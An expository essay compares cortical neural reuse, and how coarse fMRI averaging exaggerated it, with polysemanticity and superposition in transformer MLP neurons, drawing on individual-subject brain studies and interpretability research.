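# Differences between reuse in the cortex and polysemanticity in transformers

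## What is compared when cortical reuse is set beside polysemantic neurons?

Neural reuse is the use of the same brain tissue for several tasks, often from separate domains such as language and movement. Neuroscientists have described it mainly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. A unit in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input that appear unrelated. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have described such units in transformers, the kind of network that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on.

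Cortical reuse and polysemanticity both involve one part serving more than one purpose, but they differ more than that shared description suggests. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compares explaining a trained network with explaining behaviour from the firing of neurons. Brain researchers have argued for decades about tissue that seems to do several jobs, and some of what they learned might help interpretability researchers avoid the same mistakes, depending on how similar the two findings are.

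### Neural reuse

Much of the evidence for reuse comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks local changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner gives one reading for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres on a side. In a typical experiment, volunteers perform a task and a control task that matches it in everything except the mental operation under study. The experimenters subtract one set of readings from the other and report where a difference remains. A cortical region is a patch of cortex, usually millimetres to centimetres across, that researchers treat as one part. They call a region active in a task when such differences fall inside it.

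Researchers long worked on the idealization that each cortical region specializes. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, was known as a language region, but it is also active when people prepare movements or recognise other people's actions. In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson gathered many such overlaps and argued that they reflect a general principle: evolution and individual development tend to reuse existing circuits for new functions instead of building new ones, and a circuit often keeps its old function when it takes on another.

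Anderson's own version, the massive redeployment hypothesis, concerns evolution. Stanislas Dehaene's related theory, neuronal recycling, concerns skills such as reading, which people invented too recently for evolution to have produced tissue for them. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what different sciences mean by "representation", gives the standard example. Reading relies on a patch of cortex called the visual word form area, which may originally have recognised objects and faces.

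The part of Anderson's account that matters most for transformers is its distinction between two senses of "function", a region's working and its uses, terms he took from Bergeron (2008). The working is the single, relatively simple operation that the region's local circuitry performs. A use is a cognitive purpose that this operation contributes to, such as reading or doing sums. On Anderson's account, a region has one working and many uses. Language and arithmetic then differ mostly in how regions combine, since they draw on many of the same regions.

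Anderson illustrates the idea with stereo equipment. In a hi-fi built from separate components, the owner can replace the tape deck without affecting the radio. In a boom-box, the radio and tape player may share chips, so changing a chip to improve one might well alter the other. He thinks the brain may be closer to the boom-box.

Finger gnosis is the ability to tell one's own fingers apart without looking. It is often tested by lightly touching one or more of a person's fingers, hidden from their view, and asking which were touched. Children who do well on such tests also tend to do well at mathematics. Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013), in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, propose that the two abilities share a circuit whose working is an "array of pointers": an ordered row of slots, each of which can refer to something stored elsewhere. Representing either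 fingers or numbers could call for ordered storage. Other explanations are that the two abilities depend on neighbouring patches of tissue that mature together, or that children link them by counting on their fingers. The same circuit also seems to take part in word generation and task-switching, which the finger-counting explanation gives no reason to expect. The proposed working is still a hypothesis, and Anderson describes his examples of workings as speculative or provisional.

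How fixed a working must be is less clear than the definition implies. In a commentary on the 2010 article, Alexia Toskos Dils and Stephen Flusberg objected that the input a circuit receives may largely shape what it does. Anderson replied that workings emerge over time, through experience and the demands of tasks, and become stable in the mature brain. He distinguished plasticity, in which a circuit gains a new use because its working changes, from reuse, in which it gains a new use while its working stays the same. He also allowed that what stays constant might be the way a circuit responds over time, rather than "one operation per region". Different cognitive functions would then arise from different combinations of circuits with suitable responses.

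### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, a vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write each layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, they are:

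h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one, then adds to the stream a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), which processes each token's vector separately.

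An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in that block. It computes an activation, a = σ(w · h′ + b), where w is a list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds a · v to the residual stream, where v is a fixed output vector, so the neuron can change only how much of v it adds. Many current models use a gated design, in which the activation is a product of two terms, but each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector.

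Training sets the weights, such as w and v, which stay the same while the model runs, but the model computes new activations for every text. Since it applies the same MLP weights at every token, a single neuron has as many activations as the text has tokens. This is a small difference from brain tissue. Anderson points out that a computer program reuses a component by making copies of it at run time, whereas a brain has only one physical circuit. A transformer resembles the program in this respect, because the same neuron can respond to one thing at the twelfth token and another at the fortieth without the two computations competing for it.

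### Polysemanticity and superposition

MLP neurons often don't stand for a single concept, which makes it hard to describe a network neuron by neuron. In one small language model, interpretability researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, which have no obvious concept in common.

Barez and colleagues define polysemanticity more strictly than everyday usage does. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour in connection with both concepts. A neuron's response to Korean text, for example, would not count if it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are and how much they hinder analysis. In *Language Model Circuits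 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as those produced by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating mixed activations.

The definition depends on an observer's judgment that two concepts are distinct. Suppose a neuron responds to closing brackets, to the last line of a letter and to the word "finally". One researcher may call the neuron polysemantic, while another may notice that each input marks the end of something and conclude that the neuron has one concept. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, so a researcher could look hard for what the inputs share and still miss it.

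Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than d features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes some interference, since measuring the strength of one feature also picks up a little of the others. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity.

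Polysemanticity does not imply superposition. A layer might represent only a few features along perpendicular directions and still have polysemantic neurons, because those directions do not line up with individual neurons. A change of coordinates would then separate the features completely, which is impossible under superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes that result to random initial weights. It also gives tokenization as a possible cause of polysemanticity, because tokenizers split words into fragments, and a fragment that occurs in many different words has no single meaning. In large language models, polysemanticity is observed, while superposition remains a hypothesis about its cause.

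### A region and a neuron are different sizes of thing

Anderson's statement is about regions of the cortex. Even in the finer of the two divisions he used, each region covers about 1.5 square centimetres. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an average of about 80,000 neurons under each square millimetre of human cortex, so one of these regions holds roughly 12 million neurons.

Estimates of the number of neurons in a voxel vary more. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* puts typical voxels at 2 to 4 millimetres on a side and cortical density at about 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* uses a density about a third as large. The table gives the range of neuron counts that these two densities imply for a 3-millimetre voxel full of cortex. It also includes columns, which are groups of neurons with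 similar responses that run through the depth of the cortex.

| Part of the cortex | Size | Neurons inside |
|---|---|---|
| Region in Anderson's finer division | 1.5 cm² of surface | about 12 million |
| Voxel | 3 mm on a side | about 0.4 to 1.4 million |
| Column | 0.2 to 0.5 mm across | about 2,500 to 16,000 |
| Single neuron | | 1 |

For comparison, the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 307,000 MLP neurons. One small cortical region contains around 40 times as many cells. Cells and MLP neurons are not equivalent units of computing power, so the ratio means little by itself, but it does show how odd the usual comparison is, since it compares a claim about a patch of 12 million cells with a claim about one unit. A closer counterpart to a multi-purpose region would be something like a whole transformer layer, and it would not be surprising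 if a whole layer contributed to both translation and arithmetic.

Because of this mismatch in scale, a region's involvement in two tasks does not show that its individual neurons are involved in both. Every cell might contribute to both tasks, or half the cells might serve one task and half the other, since the scanner measures only their summed activity. The inference does hold in the other direction. If a single neuron responds to two kinds of input, then the region or layer that contains it does too, at least in that neuron. A like-for-like comparison would set MLP neurons beside single biological neurons, some of which show mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of several task variables.

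A cortical region is called reused when it is active in several tasks, such as naming pictures or judging distances, each of which lasts for seconds or more and involves many mental operations. An MLP neuron is called polysemantic when it responds to several kinds of input, which researchers usually find by collecting the stretches of text that activate the neuron most. By that method, a neuron that responds only to commas would count as highly specific, yet it would be active in nearly every task that involves written English. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests would count as polysemantic but might stay silent through most tasks.

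Reuse also implies that a circuit had an earlier job before it acquired another. Polysemanticity does not imply this order, since a neuron may come to respond to all its kinds of input over the same stretch of training. *Use and usability* draws what may be the closer parallel to reuse in artificial networks, in which engineers train a network on one task and then train it further on a new one, so that representations from the first serve the second.

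The deepest difference is whether the things that share a brain region or neuron have something else in common. In Anderson's theory they do, because the region performs the same working for each of them. Fingers and numbers, if the proposal is right, both use ordered storage, and discovering this would explain their overlap. Under superposition, the things may have nothing like this in common. Citations and Korean text would share a neuron because the network had more features than neurons, and perhaps because the two seldom occur at the same token.

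An MLP neuron has a working in a thin sense, because its input weights and output vector stay fixed while the model runs. We can write that working down exactly, but it is a piece of arithmetic, and knowing it does not reveal whether the inputs that drive the neuron have anything in common. One meaningful operation with many uses can look just like a set of unrelated features in one unit. In both cases, the same part is active on many dissimilar occasions, and only an account of what it contributes on each occasion could distinguish the two.

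### When a lesson carries over

Brains and transformers differ in many ways besides scale. Brain tissue occupies space, and its long connections use material and energy and delay signals. Its cells are noisy, its connections keep changing, and most instruments give only a coarse view of it. A transformer has no physical layout in the relevant sense, its weights stay fixed while it runs, and anyone who has those weights can record every activation. These differences alone don't determine what interpretability researchers can learn from neuroscience. *A Path Already Walked* proposes bringing the tools of network neuroscience to transformers through "a disciplined import rather than a loose brain analogy". That discipline requires examining how each conclusion was reached.

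A difference between brains and transformers blocks a lesson from carrying over only if the argument for that lesson relies on the property that differs. Checking this means writing out the argument and examining its premises one at a time.

A brain region active in two tasks may contain two separate groups of specialized cells. An instrument that combines the activity of many cells into one reading may not distinguish them. The same problem can arise in a transformer when a researcher averages over a whole layer, but not when they record a single MLP neuron.

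Other lessons depend on pressures specific to living tissue. One of Anderson's arguments for fixed workings, for example, starts from the premise that long connections in the brain use more resources than short ones. If any patch of cortex could easily take on any job, he argues, evolution would have assembled each new ability from neighbouring patches. Yet language, a recent ability, draws on more widely scattered regions than vision does. He concludes that something about local circuits is relatively fixed, so a new ability has to use suitable circuits wherever they already are. This argument doesn't support fixed workings in transformers, because a component can use whatever any earlier layer added to the residual stream, and using a distant layer's output takes no more resources than using a nearby one's. Scattered components would therefore be unsurprising whether or not each had a fixed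 working. Transformer components might still have fixed workings, but a case for them would need other premises.

Some arguments use no biological premise. One concerns reverse inference, in which neuroscientists conclude that a mental process took place because a region associated with it was active. Anderson regards such conclusions as deeply uncertain if regions have many uses, and the reason is elementary probability. If a part is active in exactly one of ten equally likely tasks, seeing it active identifies the task with certainty. If it is active in eight of the ten, seeing it active raises the probability of each of those eight only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8. The calculation requires that one part be active on several different occasions, and it applies equally to a patch of cortex or an MLP neuron, and to a blurred or exact recording.

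## How much cortical reuse was produced by coarse brain measurement?

Much of the evidence for neural reuse came from brain maps that combine scans of many people. Such a map can show one patch of cortex responding to two tasks even if no individual volunteer has a patch that does. Over the past fifteen years, neuroscientists have re-examined several disputed areas by analysing each person separately, which eliminated some of the overlap but not all of it.

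### How a scan becomes a map

The blood-oxygen signal that fMRI records lags neural activity by a few seconds. It also spreads somewhat beyond the cells that caused it, because it comes from vessels that supply whole groups of neighbouring cells.

The scanner sums this signal over each voxel. *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2013) used voxels of 2.1 by 2.1 by 4 mm, each of which would hold roughly 300,000 to 900,000 neurons at typical cortical densities. A voxel that straddles the border between two specialized patches mixes their signals.

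Researchers usually smooth the readings next, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values in and around it. This reduces random noise, but it also spreads part of each patch's signal across its border.

To compare people, software then warps each brain to fit a common template, using anatomical landmarks such as the folds. EvLab's *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?*, a page from Fedorenko's research group at MIT, explains that the boundaries between types of tissue often do not follow the folds in association cortex, the large part of the cortex not devoted mainly to the senses or movement. Even perfect alignment of the folds would therefore not reliably align these boundaries across people. *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* (Braga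 and Buckner, 2017) notes that functional areas also differ between people in size, shape and position on the surface.

Finally, the researchers average the aligned readings at each coordinate, run a statistical test there and colour the coordinate if the result passes a threshold. The threshold has to be strict because there are so many tests. *The entire brain, more or less, is at work* (Aliko, Franch and colleagues) gives the example of a map with 250,000 voxels, for which the simplest correction lowers the usual cutoff of 0.05 to 0.0000002. Many researchers use milder corrections, because neighbouring voxels are not independent. Either way, the result is a yes-or-no map for each task, and an overlap between two of these maps doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks share tissue.

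### Two patches and a border that moves

Suppose everyone has a language patch and an arithmetic patch side by side, each 6 mm wide, and neither responds to the other's task. The border between them varies across people by up to 6 mm on either side of its average position, with every position in that range equally likely. The average position is 0, language is on the left, and we assume the scanner is otherwise perfect.

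In a person whose border is at b, the language patch runs from b − 6 to b and the arithmetic patch from b to b + 6. The point at 0 is in the language patch of everyone whose border is to its right, and in the arithmetic patch of everyone whose border is to its left. Half the population has a border on each side, so the group average at 0 is half the full response for both language and arithmetic. The same calculation works at other points.

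| Distance from average border | Group response to language | Group response to arithmetic | People whose tissue there responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 mm | 25% | 0% | none |
| −6 mm | 50% | 0% | none |
| −3 mm | 50% | 25% | none |
| 0 mm | 50% | 50% | none |
| 3 mm | 25% | 50% | none |
| 6 mm | 0% | 50% | none |
| 9 mm | 0% | 25% | none |

If researchers colour every point that reaches a quarter of the full response, the language area appears to run from −9 to 3 mm and the arithmetic area from −3 to 9 mm. Each looks 12 mm wide, twice its true width, and they overlap by 6 mm. A cutoff above half the full response would remove both areas from the map. Real analyses also lose areas this way. According to EvLab, the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, often fails to appear in group analyses although every individual has it.

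The Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0 for maps that don't overlap and 1 for identical maps. In the example, the true value is 0 in every person, but the group maps at the one-quarter cutoff give 0.5. Published values can be higher. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* describes 60 adults who performed 12 intelligence-test tasks in the scanner. The Dice coefficients between pairs of group-average task maps averaged 0.8 and were never below 0.7. Those tasks may well share tissue, but the coefficient doesn't show that they do, because completely separate patches could also produce 0.8 if the border moved by 12 mm instead of 6 and the cutoff was lenient enough.

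Analysing people separately reduces false overlap but doesn't eliminate it, because blurring within one brain also creates some. Fedorenko and colleagues smoothed their data with a 4 mm filter. If 4 mm is the filter's width at half its height, as is usual, then smoothing one person's two patches and applying the one-quarter cutoff gives a shared strip about 2.3 mm wide.

Large analysis regions can also make separate patches look like reuse. A region in Anderson's finer division has the area of a square about 12 mm on a side, so both patches could fit inside one. A researcher who counted which tasks activate which regions would record that region as shared, even with flawless scans of a single person.

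### Broca's area, one person at a time

Researchers can avoid this problem by finding the patches separately in each brain. Fedorenko's group does this with a functional localizer, a task that identifies the relevant voxels in each person. The group measures how those voxels respond to other tasks and only then averages across people, so it doesn't matter if one person's patch is a centimetre away from another's.

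*Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher, 2011) used this method and found that language regions responded weakly or not at all to demanding non-language tasks, such as arithmetic. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) applied the method to Broca’s area, which had become a standard example of overlap, using some of the same data.

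Forty native English speakers read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords. After each, they judged whether a particular item had appeared in it. Within each person's Broca's area, the researchers marked the voxels that responded more to sentences as candidate language tissue. They marked the voxels that responded more to the nonword lists as candidates for general effort, since those lists are harder. Then they tested both sets on data they had not used for the marking. Between 13 and 16 of the volunteers also performed each of six other tasks, all with an easy and a hard version.

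The table shows the difference between conditions in each set of voxels, in percent signal change. Areas 45 and 44 are the front and back parts of Broca's area. For the reading task, the difference is the one used to define the voxels, and for the other tasks it is hard minus easy.

| Task | Language voxels, area 45 | Language voxels, area 44 | General voxels, area 45 | General voxels, area 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
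| Reading | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Remembering locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering digit names | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Interference task, digits | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Interference task, words | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Naming a word's colour | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The language voxels in area 45 are about as selective as the border example assumes. None of the six other tasks had a significant positive effect there. The language voxels in area 44 are less selective. Remembering digit names and naming colours each raised their response by 0.28, nearly as much as the 0.32 difference between sentences and nonwords. Some of the cells there may take part in both kinds of task, or some voxels may have picked up signal from neighbouring domain-general tissue. These measurements can't distinguish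 between the two explanations.

Language-selective and general tissue each appeared in at least 90% of the volunteers, with the language patch surrounded by general ones. A group map that shows Broca's area active during both language and arithmetic is therefore only partly right. Broca's area does contain tissue that responds to nearly any difficult task, but the part most selective for language does not respond to arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that Broca's area is not one functional unit, so it is a mistake to ask what its function is.

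### Interleaved networks

The same problem affects the large networks that neuroscientists infer from resting scans. Researchers assign two distant patches to one network if their signals rise and fall together while a person lies still. Braga and Buckner scanned four women in 24 sessions each, with about seven minutes of resting data per session. They looked for structure in half of each woman's sessions and used the other half to test what they found.

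The default network, which group studies describe as a single network, turned out to be two in all four women. Parts of the two networks lay next to each other in at least eight zones of the cortex. Only one of the networks was correlated with a region next to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The researchers tested the separation in five zones in each woman, and all 20 tests were significant. When they applied the locations that separated the networks in one woman to another's data, the separation largely vanished. Any method that assumes a coordinate has the same role in everyone would therefore have missed the separation.

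Resting correlations do not show what a network does, and Braga and Buckner left open whether the two networks had different functions. Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* by scanning 15 people 8 to 11 times each. In several zones of association cortex, they found regions specialized for language, thinking about other people, and remembering or imagining scenes. Neighbouring regions responded to working-memory load whatever the material. Averaging across people would tend to merge these regions into what looks like one versatile region.

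The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, has long had a reputation for that sort of versatility. For *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026; preprint 2025), Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues collected about two hours of resting data and six hours of task data from each of 10 people. In the group map, a large unbroken area of the frontoparietal network, which researchers associate with planning and control, dominates this part of the brain. Only 1 of the 10 people had such an area, and in the others the network was usually in pieces.

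The group map overstated the network's extent. The network covered an average of 25% of the lateral prefrontal surface in individuals, compared with 36% in the group map. Separate data from six people, collected in a stronger scanner with smaller voxels, gave similar figures of 24% and 35.5%. Ladwig and colleagues also counted the association networks within 6 to 14 mm of each point and found an average of 3.4 in individuals and 2.5 in the group map.

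Four of the 10 people came close to the border example, with patches of the language network inside the territory that the group map assigns to the frontoparietal network. These patches responded to language and not to remembering locations, while nearby frontoparietal tissue did the reverse. Matching places in the other six people did not respond more to language than to remembering locations. Averaging all 10 people would have produced weak responses to both tasks in the same place.

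The 36% and 25% figures describe the extent of one network in one part of the cortex. They can't be used as the share of all reported reuse that is spurious, because that share also depends on how each study smoothed its data, what threshold it used and how far apart the compared tasks lie in the brain. Coarse measurement also probably causes more error in lateral prefrontal cortex than in most other areas, because people differ more there.

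### Overlap that survived

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher's 2013 paper applied the individual method to frontal and parietal regions that scans had repeatedly shown becoming more active in all sorts of demanding tasks, a pattern that Duncan named the multiple-demand system. The paper acknowledges that nearly all the evidence in humans came from group averages or pooled studies, so each person could have had a cluster of specialized patches, and the general system could have existed only in the averaged maps.

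The researchers used the same seven tasks and 40 volunteers, but this time examined 18 regions, nine in each half of the brain. In each person, they marked the voxels within these regions that responded more to nonwords than to sentences. The other six tasks used words, numerals or spatial positions and taxed different abilities. In one, volunteers added three numbers in succession to a starting number. In another, they named the colour of the letters in a word such as BLUE when it was printed in green.

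Most regions responded more to the hard version than the easy one in at least six of the seven tasks. Within individual people, on average, at least half of the marked voxels showed significant effects for the other tasks. Not every large piece of cortex shows this sharing. When the researchers repeated the procedure in the temporal poles, at the front of the temporal lobes, they found only about seven candidate voxels per region, and these did not respond to difficulty in any of the other tasks.

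The study's design weakens the claim a little, because everyone did the reading task but only 13 to 16 people did each of the others, or about two further tasks per person. The seven-way overlap therefore combines partial overlaps from different people, although the researchers found similar results when they used other tasks to mark the voxels.

Ladwig and colleagues filled much of this gap by having each volunteer do eight control tasks. Within one person, the patterns of prefrontal activity for different control tasks had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with only 0.27 for the same task in different people. A person's map for remembering locations looked more like their own map for an attention task than like someone else's map for remembering locations. This similarity was specific to control, since the maps for language, for thinking about other people and for imagining scenes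 had an average correlation of 0.00 with one another.

Blur may have contributed even here. Activity in the control tasks often peaked near borders between the three networks most involved, and the researchers say that signal spilling over from both sides might partly explain the peaks. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because some parts of those networks hardly responded.

The multiple-demand system also covers a limited part of the cortex. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) mapped the areas of 449 people individually and found 10 core areas among the 180 in each half of the brain. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* counts a further 17 with weaker shared activity, which brings the total to 27, or 15% of the areas. The sharing does extend across the senses. *Precise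 Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* reports almost identical effects of difficulty for visual and auditory tasks, in individuals as well as in the group.

Group averaging can even hide real overlap. *Functional connectivity of task context representations in prefrontal nodes* describes 12 people who each had clusters of voxels that responded to all three tasks. The scale on a map of the clusters' locations went up to only a third of the participants. A strict group threshold could therefore have missed these clusters, even though every one of the 12 people had them.

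These tasks may share a single operation, such as holding a goal in mind or concentrating. If so, the multiple-demand system fits Anderson's picture of one working with many uses, but it gives less support to the idea that unrelated skills reuse one another's tissue. The system also offers another explanation for some older overlaps. If one study compares complicated sentences with simple ones, and another compares hard sums with easy ones, both comparisons will activate the multiple-demand system. Researchers may then conclude that the same region handles grammar and arithmetic, when its contribution to both was general effort. Fedorenko and colleagues warn against this misreading and suggest adding a demanding, unrelated task to each experiment as a check. Better resolution would not correct the misreading, because the tissue really is active in both studies.

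### Sharing that averaging hides

Aliko and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that "language regions" are partly a product of averaging over words as well as people, and that language involves much more of the brain than the maps suggest.

Suppose that hearing any word activates a region near the auditory cortex, while a region involved in movement responds only to action words, which are a tenth of the words in an experiment. Averaging over all the words leaves the first region's response unchanged but reduces the second's to a tenth of its response to action words. A strict threshold then removes the second region from the map, and readers conclude that it has nothing to do with language. Averaging over people also weakens responses that occur in different places in different people. Verbs such as "throw" activate the right motor cortex more than the left in left-handed people,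 and the left more than the right in right-handed people.

Aliko and colleagues tested the idea using meta-analyses, scans of people watching films or listening to audiobooks, and recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Activity was concentrated in the usual language regions when they averaged over words, but spread across the brain when they separated words by type. They describe the usual regions as hubs whose connections change from moment to moment and reach about 40% of the rest of the brain.

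This objection still applies to localizers. Fedorenko's method avoids averaging over people, but it still averages over many sentences and applies a threshold within each person. A region that helps with only a few kinds of word could fall below that threshold.

However, activity in motor cortex after the word "throw" does not show that understanding the word depends on that activity, because the listener may understand first and picture the action afterwards. Aliko and colleagues reply that the responses come too early for that, 50 to 150 milliseconds after the word begins. The dispute is also partly about what counts as language. Researchers who use localizers tend to treat the wider activity as belonging to other systems that language engages, whereas Aliko and colleagues regard it as part of processing the word.

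The two positions conflict less over reuse than their titles suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues found that the language patch in Broca's area does not respond to arithmetic, but understanding a verb could still draw on tissue that mainly controls arm movement. This would be reuse, and a thresholded average would miss it. Measurement has therefore probably exaggerated sharing between close neighbours and understated the sharing of tissue that contributes to a task only occasionally. None of the individual-subject studies measured both errors together, so their net effect on estimates of total reuse is unknown.

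### Inside a voxel

Analyzing each person's scans separately accounts for borders that vary from person to person, but each voxel still sums the activity of all its cells. Individual scans therefore can't show whether the neurons of the multiple-demand system are themselves shared between tasks. Even the 1.8 mm voxels that Ladwig and colleagues used in their replication, with a stronger scanner, would each hold something like 100,000 to 300,000 neurons.

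Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies showing that the fine pattern of activity across neighbouring voxels in the multiple-demand system varies with the stimulus, the response and the task. This is indirect evidence of differences inside the shared regions, where the cells evidently don't all do the same thing every time. But the pattern could vary either because different cells are active or because the same cells fire at different rates.

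Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI, even when analyzed one person at a time, has far lower resolution than single-cell recordings in monkeys. Those recordings are better suited to detecting sharing between individual neurons.

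## Does complete access to a transformer show what its parts do?

Researchers can record each neuron in a transformer exactly, so they avoid the blurring and averaging that exaggerated overlap in the cortex. However, several of the hardest problems in brain research do not come from poor instruments.

### Olah's list of advantages

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, explains why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He was mainly thinking of image networks. The table pairs each advantage he listed with the obstacle in brain research that it removes.

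| Advantage with artificial networks | Obstacle in brain research |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise | Instruments reach few cells at a time, and cells tire and change between recordings |
| Researchers can read the strength of every connection | A wiring map gives neither the strength of a connection nor whether it excites or inhibits |
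| Researchers can switch off or edit any neuron or weight | Methods for silencing chosen cells, such as controlling them with light, are recent and harder to apply |
| Everyone can study the identical network | Every brain has different cells, and a laboratory soon loses access to the ones it recorded |
| Networks use the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study | The first visual area of the human cortex alone has about 150 million neurons |
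| Researchers can build an input from scratch that drives a chosen neuron | Natural stimuli contain many things that occur together, such as a dog's ear and a dog's head |

The first and fourth advantages rule out most of the errors that exaggerate overlap in the cortex. Researchers don't have to average over people whose cortical borders lie in different places, or sum a million cells into one reading. Olah gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network, that he and his collaborators all know as a car detector. When they discuss it, they all mean the same neuron.

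Some of the other advantages are smaller for transformers than for image models. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one by one, whereas the largest GPT-2 has about 300 times as many MLP neurons. Researchers can build an image that strongly activates a neuron by adjusting pixels little by little, but text comes in whole tokens, which don't allow such small adjustments.

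### What the weights leave open

A researcher can read every weight and activation in a transformer, but has to infer which units to describe the network in and what a unit's response means. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled computer program. The compiled file determines everything the program does, but someone still has to work out what its parts are for.

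*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, was not enough to explain its behaviour. Transformer researchers start from a better position, because the worm's map lacked the connection strengths.

Researchers have not settled on which units to use when describing a transformer, and nothing in its weights shows which description is right. *A Path Already Walked* recounts how interpretability researchers began with individual neurons and moved on to attention heads, circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) and the features found by sparse autoencoders. A transformer's network diagram depends on which parts are chosen and on how researchers measure the strength of one part's effect on another. Barez and colleagues mention an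 alternative to circuits from the 1990s, in which researchers sorted the internal activity of a small recurrent network into a handful of states and described the network as a machine that moves between them.

### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could explain how a system works when given complete data about it. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, because engineers already understand it. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. The chip's "behaviours" were the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

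One of their methods was the counterpart of ablation. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200 and only one failed for 186. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game happened to need a particular operation while starting up. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In Anderson's terms, the experiment showed some of the transistors' uses but not their workings.

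Other methods also gave misleading results. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neuroscientists plot a cell's firing against a property of the stimulus. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they displayed has a direct role in setting it. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, as a brain scanner does with tissue, they saw brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring how areas influence one another found some true links and missed others.

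They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but neither comes close to explaining how a processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

The chip had no noise, the recordings were complete and the lesions were exact, so the failure did not depend on anything biological. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering because even intervening on the processor failed to explain how it worked. The chip study is less discouraging for transformers in one respect. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled the processor's code so that it performed one operation at a time, but they had only three games. An interpretability researcher can write a thousand prompts that differ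 in a single word and observe what changes inside the model.

A microprocessor is also a poor stand-in for a brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed using trained networks instead, because their units add up many weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the networks acquire their abilities through learning. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows beforehand how such a network works, because people who already know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing.

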